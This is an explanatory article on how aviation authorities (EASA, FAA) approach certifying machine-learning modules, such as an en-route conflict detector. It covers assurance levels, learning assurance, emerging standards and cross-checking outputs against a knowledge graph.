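# Certifying machine-learning modules in aviation and cross-checking their outputs against a knowledge graph

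## Why learned software is hard to approve in aviation

In aviation, certification is an authority's formal finding that a product meets the applicable safety requirements. For software, this finding rests largely on documents in which developers state what a program must do and show that each part of the code serves one of those written requirements. Machine learning produces software by fitting a mathematical function to examples, so much of the usual evidence does not exist. This problem affects equipment on board aircraft and on the ground, such as the systems that help air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart.

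A machine-learning module, a component that has learned one task from records of past traffic, might warn a controller in charge of a block of upper airspace that two airliners on crossing tracks will come too close to each other in eight minutes. The module gives no reason for its warning. Turning one of the airliners now uses fuel and the controller's attention, and may put it in the path of a third aircraft, but waiting is dangerous if the warning is right. Tomislav Radišić, who coordinated the European research project AISA, described an awkward version of this case in *AI assistant helps air traffic controllers maintain situational awareness*, an article from CORDIS, the European Commission's research information service. In his version, the tool indicates a conflict, but a separate store of facts about the traffic indicates that there is perhaps none. A controller can act sensibly on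 such warnings only if someone has already established how often the module errs, and under what conditions.

### How conventional software earns approval

Before anyone writes code, safety engineers list the ways a function can fail and grade each failure by its effect, from catastrophic to no safety effect. *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) gives the example of an aircraft lighting system that recognises which lamp or other device is connected to a socket. If it recognises nothing, the cabin lights stay dark, which has no safety effect because the emergency lights still work. The same failure in the emergency lights is hazardous. If the system mistakes another device for a lamp and drives it as one, it may cause a fire, so that failure is catastrophic.

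The severity of the failures determines the assurance level, which sets how rigorous the development evidence must be. For software on board aircraft the standard is DO-178C, which the American body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE developed jointly and completed in 2011. Its levels run from A, for software whose misbehaviour could have the worst effects, to E, which carries no objectives. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) both recognise it. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) describes the standard as an acceptable means of compliance but not the only one; an applicant who chooses it should satisfy every objective for the assigned level. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* is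 the European text, and the agencies have harmonised the two documents as far as practicable. An applicant may use another means of compliance but has to persuade the authority with other evidence.

The controller's conflict tool is a ground system, so the relevant standard is DO-278A, the counterpart to DO-178C for airborne software. *Certification of Safety-Critical Software Under DO-178C and DO-278A* (Jacklin, 2012) explains how the two standards relate, and *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA report for the FAA, describes them as very similar, though ground systems operate within a different regulatory scheme. According to LDRA, a vendor of software-testing tools, the planning document for a ground system uses "approval" where the airborne one uses "certification", although certification in the broad sense covers both. DO-278A also has an additional level, AL4, for ground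 systems for which AL3 was too stringent and AL5 too lenient.

| Severity of failure | DO-178C level (aircraft) | DO-278A level (ground) |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | AL1 |
| Hazardous | B | AL2 |
| Major | C | AL3 |
| No assignment | no equivalent | AL4 |
| Minor | D | AL5 |
| No effect | E | AL6 |

The level determines the objectives, which form a chain. Suppose developers are building a conflict tool by conventional programming. The system requirement is to warn of any pair of aircraft that will come within 5 nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically in the next ten minutes. The developers refine this into high-level requirements for the software, then refine those into low-level requirements detailed enough to code from. A low-level requirement might contain a formula. If d is the horizontal position of one aircraft relative to the other, v is its relative velocity,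 and both fly straight on, they are nearest after a time t = −(d · v) / |v|², at a distance of |d + vt|. A programmer turns the formula into a few lines of code that compare this distance with 5 nautical miles. Trace data link each requirement to the code and the tests, in both directions, so a reviewer can find out why any line is there.

Testers then feed the tool pairs of aircraft that will pass 4.9 and 5.1 miles apart. They also try abnormal inputs, such as a missing altitude, or two aircraft with identical velocities, for which the formula divides by zero. Code coverage measures how much of the program the tests exercised. Statement coverage means that the tests ran every statement, and decision coverage means that they also took every yes-or-no branch both ways. A line that no test has reached points to a missing test, a missing requirement, or code that nobody asked for.

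The level determines how much of this chain a project needs. At level D, the project needs sound high-level requirements and a program that meets them, with little scrutiny of how the program was developed. Level C adds low-level requirements, checks on the source code and statement coverage. Level B adds decision coverage and requires people other than the developers to verify much of the work. In Holloway and Graydon's reconstruction of the argument, every objective added at level A concerns confidence in the evidence.

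Their reconstruction also showed that the standard seldom explains why its objectives are sufficient. Long experience can stand in for that explanation as long as everyone builds software the same way. The gap matters a good deal for learned software, because when a technique makes some objectives impossible to meet, nobody can tell from the standard what a substitute would have to prove.

### Where machine learning breaks the chain

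Schweiger, Annighoefer and colleagues, in *Classification for Avionics Capabilities Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, define machine learning as problem solving that infers solutions from a large set of examples, without explicit programming for the particular problem. For a conflict module, developers collect records of aircraft pairs and the distance at which each pair eventually passed. They choose a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A training procedure changes the weights little by little until the function's outputs are close to the recorded distances. The developers then freeze the weights and run the function on new pairs. This approach is attractive because the records include the effects of turns, climbs and wind, which the straight-line formula leaves out.

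"Warn of pairs that will come within 5 miles and 1,000 feet" is as good a requirement for a learned module as for a programmed one, and testers can test against it. But with a learned module, developers don't refine that requirement step by step into the finished program. A small neural network with 20 inputs, two layers of 64 units and one output has 5,569 adjustable numbers, and no requirement corresponds to any of them. Each number has its value because, in combination with all the others, it made the total error on the training examples small. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a survey from Airbus and the University of Toulouse, concludes that developers can then no longer use traceability to show that the implementation is complete. Reviewers can still trace the code that runs the network to requirements, but they can't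 trace the numbers that determine its behaviour.

Code coverage is also uninformative for neural networks. The code that runs a typical network multiplies, adds and replaces negative values with zero in a loop. One test input executes every statement, and a handful at most will send each branch both ways. The tests would reach full coverage just as quickly if the weights were random. Luettig and colleagues therefore list the limits of white-box verification, which uses knowledge of a program's internals, among the reasons current standards do not apply directly.

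The detailed specification of a learned module is in its data. Vidot and colleagues give the example of a camera system that has to find a runway. Nobody can describe every way a runway may look in all light and weather and through imperfect sensors, so developers collect a very large number of images and rely on them to complete the description. Schweiger and colleagues describe the requirements as present in the data but invisible. A careful reader may notice a gap in a written specification, but a gap in a million records is much harder to see. If the recorded traffic happens to contain no emergency descent, for example, nothing specifies what the conflict module should output during one. Wrong labels do similar damage, since training treats them as correct. Reviewers therefore shift their attention to the operational design domain, which is the stated range of conditions in which the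 module is meant to work, and to whether the data represent that range.

More testing does not easily make up for the loss. Conventional code can be tested with few cases because an engineer can read it and see that the same lines handle a pair of aircraft passing at 8 miles and a pair passing at 9. A neural network cannot be read this way, so a correct output at 8 miles guarantees little about the output at 9. Schweiger and colleagues report that, for complex learned components, testing alone cannot in practice provide as much confidence as meeting the DO-178C objectives.

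Statistics offers a partial substitute. Write r for the module's error rate over all the inputs it could ever meet, which nobody can compute, and r̂ for its error rate on the training sample. A generalisation bound, in the form that Vidot and colleagues give, is a statement that

Pr( |r − r̂| ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ

where ε depends on the complexity of the model, the number of examples and the chosen δ. With enough examples and a simple enough model, the measured error is probably close to the true one. But the usual bounds assume that new inputs come from the same source as the sample, and they concern an average. A module that errs on 1% of all pairs may err on half of the pairs that involve some rare aircraft type, if such pairs make up 2% of the traffic. For this reason De Petris, De Visscher and colleagues, in *A Framework to Use Machine Learning and Provide Assurance*, require of safety-critical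 air traffic applications an error rate that stays constant across different combinations of conditions. They add that developers must show a model to be safe in rare events and even in events absent from its data, which is a great deal to ask of any sample.

### The problems that need an answer

An applicant who wants approval for a learned module has to deal with at least the following.

- Opacity. The module predicts a conflict, and neither the controller nor the engineer can tell which feature of the traffic produced the prediction.
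- Generalisation. A module trained on calm days meets an afternoon on which half the traffic is deviating around thunderstorms.
- Unstable predictions. A radar position shifts by a few dozen metres, well within normal measurement error, and the output flips from conflict to no conflict.
- Drift. A module trained on the traffic of 2019 goes into service after the pandemic has changed how people travel.
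- Over-reliance by users. After months of correct warnings a controller stops looking for conflicts, and then misses the one that the module has missed as well.

Operators of highly automated systems can lose touch with the situation they supervise, and better accuracy may make this worse. Radišić, Andraši and colleagues (2020) cite research on this "out-of-the-loop" effect in *The Proposal of a Concept of Artificial Situational Awareness in ATC*, the paper that laid out the idea behind AISA. They expect some of the effect to remain at high levels of automation whatever the countermeasures. Retraining a model on newer data is the obvious cure for drift, but it changes the model that the authority approved. *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, a 2026 overview in Military & Aerospace Electronics, lists retraining among the open certification questions.

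A learned model's opacity may depend on who needs the explanation. Vidot and colleagues distinguish four parties who may need one: the designer, the authority, the pilot and the accident investigator. A designer looking for a fault can spend a week on one prediction, but someone who must act within a minute, such as a controller on the ground, needs a much shorter explanation.

### En-route control and the knowledge graph

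En-route controllers handle aircraft between the departure and arrival areas, mostly in cruise. They usually work a sector in pairs. The executive controller talks to the pilots, and the planning controller coordinates traffic with neighbouring sectors. Their workload limits how many aircraft a sector can take. Radišić and colleagues note that European en-route delays rose by 104% in 2018, mainly because of a lack of control capacity, while traffic grew by only 3.8%. This lack of capacity has led to interest in automation.

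The controllers' first duty is to maintain the separation minima, the smallest permitted distances between aircraft. In the en-route case here, these are 5 nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. Aircraft need to meet only one of the two, so an aircraft 2 miles away but 2,000 feet higher is properly separated. A conflict occurs when two aircraft are on course to lose both kinds of separation at the same time.

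A knowledge graph is a store of facts in the form of linked statements, each with a subject, a relation and an object, together with a vocabulary and with rules from which further facts follow. Three facts about the pair in the controller's warning could be these:

- Flight A – has cleared altitude – 34,000 feet
- Flight B – has cleared altitude – 36,000 feet
- The sector – has vertical minimum – 1,000 feet

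If a rule is added that two flights are not in conflict while they hold cleared altitudes at least the vertical minimum apart, a reasoning program can derive that A and B are not in conflict and display the facts and rule it used. This suggests that the module's warning is a false alarm, but the warning may be right if flight B has begun to descend without clearance. In that case, the cleared altitudes in the graph are still correct as records, but the rule no longer applies. A mismatch between the module and the graph is therefore a reason to doubt both.

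Schrefl, Neumayr and colleagues (2022) observe in *Creating an ATC knowledge graph in support of the artificial situational awareness* that neural networks lack transparency, while rule-based systems often cannot learn. Rule-based systems also have the better record with certification. According to Schweiger and colleagues, researchers who test-flew AI-based pilot aids in the 1990s concluded that deterministic knowledge-based systems could meet the objectives of DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, and that systems able to learn were unlikely to appear in civil aircraft. A knowledge graph may therefore provide a check on the learned module that a reviewer can follow line by line, though somebody still has to show that the graph's facts are current and its rules correct.

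Checking a learned module's outputs against a knowledge graph in real time is one of four measures that can together support the module in service. Design-time assurance comes first. It consists of planned evidence about the data, training and tests, and EASA and the FAA are developing guidance for it. In parallel running, the module runs on live traffic beside the legacy system (the approved equipment and procedures already in use), and the legacy system keeps the authority. Controlled retraining treats each retrained model as a new version that needs its own evidence.

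AISA (AI Situational Awareness Foundation for Advancing Automation) was a research project that aimed to join machine-learning modules to a knowledge graph of en-route traffic, so that people and machine could share one picture of the situation. The SESAR Joint Undertaking, a public-private partnership for modernising European air traffic management, funded it from 1 June 2020 to the end of November 2022. The University of Zagreb coordinated the project, and its partners were Johannes Kepler University Linz, Technische Universität Braunschweig, Universidad Politécnica de Madrid, the Zurich University of Applied Sciences, the Swiss air navigation service provider Skyguide and Slot Consulting. Its successor, AWARE, began in June 2024 and, according to CORDIS, extends the shared picture to include the controller's intentions and goals.

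## Rules and standards for machine learning in aviation

As of late 2026, Europe has no binding aviation rule written specifically for machine learning. The general safety rules apply in full to a product such as a learned conflict detector for a control centre. The authority sets out any further expectations in guidance papers and draft rules, or in an agreement with one applicant about one product. The FAA started with such agreements, while EASA wrote general guidance first.

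In a paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) listed questions that an authority can raise early. Adapting these to the conflict detector, an authority might ask what a controller may decide based on a warning and what nobody should use the module for. It might also ask how the developers selected and labelled the traffic records, and whether the test evidence covers abnormal traffic as well as ordinary days. Other questions are whether the controller's expected role is realistic when something goes wrong, and who will notice if the module's performance declines after a year in service.

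### EASA's building blocks and AI levels

EASA sets out its detailed expectations in its concept papers. The latest final one, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (Issue 02, March 2024), divides the applicant's work into four building blocks. One is the trustworthiness analysis, in which the applicant describes the application and its users, and assesses safety, information security and ethics. Another, AI assurance, covers how the developers built the model, and whether engineers and accident investigators can find out why it behaved as it did. A third, human factors, covers what the end user sees, how person and machine divide the work, and how they manage errors and failures.

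Safety risk mitigation, the remaining block, matters most when nobody can fully explain the model. In that case, EASA expects additional safety measures, according to *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, a comparison of the European and American approaches by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers from two helicopter makers and an avionics company. Checking a module's outputs against a knowledge graph could be one such measure.

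Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists de-skilling among the topics of EASA's ethical assessment. This is relevant to air traffic control, because a controller who seldom has to look for conflicts may get worse at finding them. EASA (2025) also asked European aviation professionals for their views on AI ethics. Two thirds of the respondents rejected at least one AI scenario, according to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*.

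Within AI assurance, learning assurance is the largest new demand. It follows a W-shaped process, which adds data and training steps to the usual V-shaped process of requirements and verification. One difficulty is showing that the data cover the whole operational design domain. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) describes EASA's suggestion to divide the input space into boxes and check how much data each box contains. Dividing each of 20 inputs into only three ranges gives 3²⁰ boxes, or about 3.5 billion. A million traffic records would leave more than 99.9% of them empty. Many of the empty boxes describe impossible flights, but someone has to show which ones do.

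EASA also sorts applications into AI levels by how the system and its human user share decisions. The conflict tools in this table are examples.

| AI level | Who decides | A conflict tool at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | People, with no direct contact with the AI | Analyses recorded traffic in the background |
| 1A | The human, with help in perceiving the situation | Marks a pair of aircraft as a likely conflict |
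| 1B | The human, with help in choosing an action | Proposes a turn for one of them |
| 2A, 2B | The AI can act, while the human supervises and can override it | Sends the turn instruction itself, with the controller watching |
| 3A | The AI, with a human who can step in when alerted | Separates the traffic and calls a remote supervisor if it gets into difficulty |
| 3B | The AI alone | Separates the traffic with nobody present |

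The AI level is independent of the assurance level. A tool that only marks pairs on a screen is at level 1A, but its failures may still be serious if controllers have come to depend on it. EASA therefore limits the assurance level too. Bezzecchi and colleagues quote it as saying that it will initially accept only applications whose learned components include no items at assurance levels A or B. Developers must also have trained the model on labelled examples before use. EASA does not allow a lower assurance level just because the learned part is a small piece of a larger system.

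The limit on criticality affects the design of the whole system. If a missed conflict would be hazardous when controllers rely on the module alone, the applicant needs other protections, such as an independent alert, to make the consequences of a module failure milder. For higher AI levels, Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, says in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that EASA expects to approve no system at level 2 or 3A before 2035, and none at 3B until 2050.

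### From guidance to regulation

A concept paper is not binding by itself. EASA describes Issue 02 as a first set of usable objectives and warns that the information in it does not guarantee approval. The guidance becomes binding in a project when EASA refers to it in a Certification Review Item, a document that settles a particular question between the agency and an applicant. EASA can also impose special conditions, which are extra requirements for design features that the existing rules did not foresee. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA has used these instruments for the first AI applications from several manufacturers.

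On 3 June 2026, EASA published *EASA Artificial Intelligence Concept Paper – Proposed Issue 03*. EASA (2026) calls it the final concept paper under AI Roadmap 2.0, the agency's May 2023 plan. The paper adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit facts and rules. It also extends the guidance to level 3. Comments closed on 12 August. EASA's publication page still lists the paper as a proposed issue, so Issue 02 remains the latest final text.

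An unsigned blog post on the opening chapters, *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), describes a new idea in the draft, "net safety benefit". Certification has traditionally examined what happens when a system fails and given no credit for accidents it prevents. Under the draft, an applicant who demonstrates that a system makes operations safer overall could have the required assurance level lowered by one step. An EASA board would judge each case, and the reduction would never apply to the most catastrophic failure conditions. This could help a conflict detector, whose main purpose is to catch conflicts that people miss. A new module has no operational record to prove the benefit, but the draft allows for "shadow operations", which resemble parallel running, to collect such data.

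EASA plans to develop formal rules through rulemaking task RMT.0742. The task's terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, use Issue 02 as the starting point and set out plans for a general framework with generic means of compliance, followed by changes to the rules for each part of aviation. The list of regulations to amend has 17 entries, ranging from airworthiness to controller licensing.

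EASA published its first proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It is titled *Detailed specifications and associated acceptable means of compliance and guidance material: Artificial intelligence trustworthiness* (Czech Civil Aviation Authority, *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07*, 2025) and covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them. As a proposal, it has no legal force. Comments closed in March 2026, and *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that the responses were still outstanding. A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual domains. Unmanned Airspace, a trade news site, reported that EASA planned it for 2026, but it had not been published as of September.

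EASA's statements to Halldale indicate that the first proposal would require an organisation to define the conditions in which its system operates and keep the training data separate from the test data. Once the system was in service, the organisation would have to measure its performance, detect deviations and keep records that an investigator could follow. The model could not keep learning during operation. Developers would train any new version offline and introduce it through a controlled change process.

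### How the EU AI Act reaches aviation

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. Chapter III, Section 2 sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, including risk management, data governance, transparency and human oversight. These apply to aviation indirectly, through Article 108, which amends the Basic Regulation, (EU) 2018/1139, the foundation of European aviation safety law. Under the amendment, the European Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it makes aviation rules about AI safety components. EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response to the high-risk requirements. A manufacturer can therefore expect to meet most of the Act's requirements through the aviation rules and the authority it already deals with.

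The timetable has changed since EASA began this work. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed amending both the AI Act and the Basic Regulation. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the resulting law postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI to December 2027 and August 2028. The delay may ease the pressure on EASA's rulemaking, but applicants still have to plan without knowing the final domain-specific text.

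### What the symbolic-AI guidance means for a knowledge graph

In EASA's terminology, a knowledge graph with a reasoning program is a form of AI. Waller defines logic- and knowledge-based AI as an approach that solves problems by drawing inferences from a logic or knowledge base, and includes knowledge representation and deductive engines in it. A learned conflict detector combined with a knowledge graph would be hybrid AI, because it uses both this approach and machine learning. Waller gives conflict detection and resolution as an example of AI use in air traffic management.

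The classification removes some of the advantage that knowledge-based systems seemed to have. Schweiger and colleagues cite researchers from the 1990s who expected such systems to meet the ordinary software standard. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, EASA now distinguishes them from traditional rule-based programs. People write every rule of a traditional program into the code and can trace it, whereas a knowledge-based system uses an engine that draws its own inferences from a separate knowledge base. EASA therefore also requires the applicant to show that the knowledge base is correct, complete and representative.

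For a graph of air traffic, correctness would mean that a statement such as "flight B has cleared altitude 36,000 feet" is true at this moment, and that each rule holds for every flight to which the engine applies it. Completeness is harder to show. If a rule clears a pair of aircraft unless the graph contains an emergency, and nobody has entered an emergency that is under way, the engine will clear the pair and its explanation will look sound. Representativeness presumably concerns the range of situations the graph covers. A graph designed only for level cruise, for example, may lack the vocabulary for an aircraft that is drifting down after an engine failure.

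Someone who reads each rule in a graph separately can still miss what the rules imply together. A graph with 300 rules has 44,850 possible pairs, and a contradiction may appear only when three or four rules are combined.

A small cross-check might not need the special treatment. An applicant could reasonably argue that DO-278A already covers a dozen fixed rules written and tested as ordinary code. The argument would be much weaker for a general reasoning engine working over a large vocabulary. Applicants would benefit from settling this with EASA before they choose an architecture.

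Under a related EASA principle, an AI tool that an aviation organisation uses in its own work may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. Passing every prediction of a conflict detector through a knowledge graph would not necessarily meet this condition. The graph can verify only the predictions about which it has relevant facts and rules. If it also takes its aircraft positions from the radar data that feed the detector, one bad track can cause errors in both.

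### Approving equipment on the ground

The authority certifies an aircraft's design, and the manufacturer can then build many aircraft to it. Ground equipment in Europe follows separate legal routes under Regulations (EU) 2023/1768 and 2023/1769. EASA certifies equipment that supports controllers in separating aircraft, which would include a conflict detector in operational use. For some other equipment, an approved design organisation makes a declaration of design compliance, and the rest needs only a statement of compliance. EASA consulted on updated specifications for all three routes in NPA 2025-10, from December 2025 to March 2026.

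Before putting certified equipment into operation, an air navigation service provider must also assess the safety of the change to its own system, including its people, procedures and equipment, under Regulation (EU) 2017/373. This assessment matters more for a machine-learning module than for most equipment, because a module may perform well in the airspace that supplied its training data and badly in a neighbouring centre where more of the traffic is climbing. The provider at the second centre would need evidence from its own traffic, even if the equipment were identical.

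*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* notes that EASA also uses different grades in the two domains, with development assurance levels for aircraft and software assurance levels for air traffic management. An approval at level D in a cockpit therefore does not transfer directly to a control room. RMT.0742 covers both kinds of approval. Its second, domain-specific proposal would amend the regulations on ground equipment and service providers, and is the one that a supplier of conflict detectors most needs to see.

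In the United States, the FAA runs en-route air traffic control. It buys and operates the equipment and also oversees its safety, so suppliers deal with the agency as both regulator and customer.

### The FAA's project-by-project route

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) sets out principles but no detailed certification rules. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA wants to use the existing safety framework wherever it is adequate and to rely on industry consensus standards. It would begin with low-criticality functions and gain experience in settings such as experimental aircraft, drones and cargo flights. Like EASA, it separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which continues to change, and its first approvals will cover only learned AI. The roadmap also warns against treating AI as a person, because designers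 and developers must remain accountable.

The best-documented case is the Recommended Cruise Level function from the avionics company Collins Aerospace. It suggests an efficient altitude to the pilot, using a compact neural network in place of an algorithm that needs much more computation. Collins and the FAA classified the function at level D because the pilot decides whether to follow the suggestion. They worked through an Issue Paper, which the FAA uses for certification questions that existing guidance does not resolve. Collins described the network, its operational design domain, the source of the data and the training process, and supplied test results. The two sides agreed on a method of compliance, which the FAA recorded in an approved Issue Paper that applies to several of its equipment standards.

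Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, regard this as showing that existing processes can accommodate a neural network. However, it is a favourable case. The network replaces a known algorithm, so engineers can compute a reference answer for any test input. A conflict detector trained on recorded traffic has no such algorithm, and the true answer for a pair of aircraft exists only if the pair has flown. A poor altitude suggestion also mainly wastes fuel, and the pilot can decline it, whereas the controller gets no warning when a conflict detector misses a pair.

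In technical meetings with industry, the FAA has described six characteristics that it wants applicants to turn into requirements and then demonstrate on the deployed model. Applied to the conflict detector, they might look like this:

- Precision: how closely the predicted miss distances match those in the records.
- Behaviour: what the module outputs inside its operational design domain, and what it outputs for a flight outside it.
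- Expected error: a statistical estimate of how far predictions on new traffic will be off.
- Level of confidence: how good a given prediction is, in quantitative terms.
- Sensitivity: how much the prediction changes if a radar position moves by 50 metres.
- Data completeness: whether the records cover all the input values that the module may validly receive.

### The joint industry standard

Neither authority wants to maintain its own technical standard for machine learning indefinitely. Both already accept DO-178C for conventional software, and a joint group of EUROCAE and SAE, an American standards body, is trying to produce a standard for machine learning that both will accept. EUROCAE will publish it as ED-324 and SAE as ARP6983. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) gives its title as *Process Standard for Development and Certification Approval of Aeronautical Products Implementing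 AI*. According to EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the standard will apply to aerial vehicles and ground equipment.

The draft introduces the machine-learning constituent, a unit between the whole system and its individual pieces of software and hardware. It consists of one or more models and the processing of their input and output data. For the conflict detector, it would include the code that turns radar tracks into the network's inputs. A mistake in that code, such as confusing feet with metres, can ruin the predictions of an excellent network. The constituent has its own requirements, data management, training and verification. After that, DO-178C and its hardware counterpart apply unchanged, with an additional check that the model performs on the target computer as it did after training.

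The committee opened the draft to public comment in August 2025. Bezzecchi and colleagues then expected publication in mid-2026. However, *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) records that EUROCAE still listed it as a draft on 2 October 2026, with a target date of 31 December. EUROCAE plans to publish a supporting report and a separate analysis of reinforcement learning in June 2027. The first edition will cover only levels C and D because the committee has not agreed on guidance for A and B.

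Both agencies take part in the work but have different concerns about the result. EASA needs the standard in time for RMT.0742 and wants it to keep covering air traffic management. The FAA objects that the draft concentrates on how developers work and gives too little weight to measurements of the finished model. DO-178C is supported by long experience, which a process standard for machine learning lacks. But the measurements also depend on a sound process, since a low error rate is not valid evidence of performance if test records leaked into the training set.

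### The two approaches compared

| Point | EASA | FAA |
|---|---|---|
| Order of work | General guidance and objectives, then approvals | Individual projects, then general guidance |
| Main AI document | Concept papers, with draft rules under way | Roadmap of 2024, without detailed rules |
| Instrument in a project | Certification Review Item or special condition | Issue Paper |
| Criticality at first | Nothing at levels A or B | Low-criticality functions first, such as level D advice |
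| Learning in service | Excluded | Excluded from first approvals |
| Emphasis of the evidence | Data, learning process, explanations and human factors, with measured performance | Measured characteristics of the deployed model |
| Classification by human role | Levels 0 to 3 | No equivalent scale in the roadmap's principles |
| Concern about ED-324 | Timing and coverage of ground systems | Too much emphasis on process |

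An applicant in Europe can see most of the likely demands in advance, but has to prepare for many objectives, some of which have not yet been tried on a certified product. An American applicant can agree on a shorter list that fits the product, but the next company may learn little from that agreement, especially if the details remain confidential. Bezzecchi and colleagues fear that applicants will have to do the work twice, and advise them to design modules that can satisfy the stricter authority on each point.

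The FAA and EASA have promised to cooperate more closely. *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (Ryan, 2026) reported in June that their leaders would regularly review certification pathways and flight-deck automation together. These reviews may reduce duplicate work, but the agencies would still have to agree on the evidence before accepting each other's approval of a learned module.

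### First approvals and certification as a continuing process

EASA's first approval of an AI-based system has been slow to appear. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected formal approvals by the end of 2025. According to CAPA, Guillaume Soudain, who manages EASA's AI programme, later mentioned an AI-based traffic detection system that might receive its certificate early in 2026. EASA's September 2026 survey of its recent AI work lists guidance, a rule proposal and research, but no approved product. The absence is weak evidence that the project has slipped, because the survey was not a register of certificates. It is unclear whether EASA has approved the system and, if so, at what assurance level, though its stated policy would rule out levels A and B. Soudain said that continuous safety assessment would follow once the system was in service.

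That condition departs from the usual view of certification as a finding an authority makes once, before a product enters service. HUCAN, a SESAR research project on approving highly automated systems, argues that certification should be a continuing process. The argument is strong for learned modules because their evidence describes the traffic from which the data came, and traffic changes even when the software does not. If an airline introduces a new aircraft type or a neighbouring state closes its airspace, the original test results describe a situation that no longer exists. EASA's plans for monitoring in service are a partial step towards continuing certification, but they do not make the certificate itself provisional.

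Pilots' organisations accept continued monitoring but do not want it to lower the standards for initial certification. The European Cockpit Association (ECA) told Halldale that AI must meet the same certification standards as any other aviation system, and that "black box" systems are unsuitable for safety-critical use. Taken literally, the second condition would exclude most deep neural networks from such use. In their joint paper, *ECA & IFALPA on Artificial Intelligence in Civil Aviation* (2025), the ECA and the international pilots' federation (IFALPA) also insist that people keep full control and accountability.

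A continuing process would need more staff at the authorities, and manufacturers would find it harder to plan if an approval could lapse at any review. Monitoring can also be slow to detect changes in a low miss rate. Suppose a control centre has 20 real conflicts a day, or 7,300 a year, and the module misses one in 10,000. The centre would expect fewer than one miss a year. If the miss rate doubled, the centre would expect between one and two, and several years might pass before anyone could tell the change from chance.

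## Learning assurance applied to a conflict detector

Learning assurance is planned evidence that a model's data, training and testing justify confidence in its behaviour on new inputs. Public examples from air traffic control are rare. *Learning Assurance Analysis for Further Certification Process of Machine Learning Techniques* (Pérez-Castán, Pérez Sanz and colleagues, 2022) reports one of the first, an analysis of AISA's conflict detector. The detector scored extremely well, but a closer look at its predictions revealed faults that were not apparent from the scores. The work was at technology readiness level 1, the lowest on the usual scale, so the detector was not being proposed for operational use.

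The detector uses the positions, speeds and headings of two aircraft to predict the minimum distance between them. It also predicts whether the pair is a situation of interest, meaning that the aircraft will pass within 10 nautical miles and 1,000 feet of each other. The researchers chose a horizontal margin wider than the 5-mile separation minimum because a classifier makes most of its errors near the border between its classes, and they did not want that border at the minimum itself. Conventional tools predict both trajectories and measure the distance between them. This detector learned the outcome directly from past pairs, although its inputs include some figures derived from trajectory predictions.

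### The eleven steps of the W

EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops software for autonomous flight, created the W-shaped process in a joint project and published it in March 2020 in a report known as CoDANN. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps again and extends the work to the computers on which models run. The usual V-shaped process goes down from requirements to code and back up through testing. The W goes down from requirements to training, up to a test of the trained model, down again to its implementation on the operational computer, and up to the verification of the whole system.

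| Step | What it produces | Covered in the 2022 study |
|---|---|---|
| 1. System requirements and design | A description of the tool, its users and its operating conditions | No |
| 2. Requirements for the machine-learning part | Performance, safety and data requirements, and the operational design domain | No |
| 3. Data management | Checked training, validation and test sets | Yes |
| 4. Learning process management | The type of model, the metrics and their acceptable levels | Yes |
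| 5. Model training | A trained model and the records of its training | Yes |
| 6. Learning process verification | Test results for the trained model | Yes |
| 7. Model implementation | A version that runs on the operational computer | No |
| 8. Inference model verification and integration | Evidence that this version behaves like the trained model | No |
| 9. Independent data and learning verification | Confirmation that the data covered the domain and the tests were complete | No |
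| 10. Verification of the machine-learning requirements | A result for every requirement from step 2 | No |
| 11. System requirements verification | A result for every requirement on the whole tool | No |

### Steps 1 and 2: requirements

In step 2, EASA expects developers to specify how well the module must perform, how it will recognise inputs from outside its domain, and what quality of data it needs. The data requirements cover accuracy, resolution, origin, labelling and the independence of the test set. For a conflict detector, they might include positions accurate to 50 metres and enough examples of aircraft climbing at 3,000 feet per minute. Developers must also define the operational design domain, but *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications* (Werner, 2025) points out that EASA provides no format or method for doing so.

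Pérez-Castán and colleagues skipped this step, as researchers on an early concept usually do, and set no specific data requirements. The omission matters in step 6, because the detector cannot pass or fail a test if nobody has stated how many situations of interest it may miss.

They did set limits on valid inputs, but took them from the data after collecting it. Altitudes ran from 36,025 to 44,950 feet, for example, and ground speeds from 343 to 555 knots. The detector should not consider a sample outside these ranges. This reverses the order that EASA intends, in which the domain determines what data to collect. Limits taken from the data always fit the data, so checking the data against them can't show that some kind of flight is missing. The fastest descent in the records was 2,928 feet per minute. An airliner in an emergency descent at 5,000 feet per minute would be outside the limits,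 and the controller would get no prediction for it.

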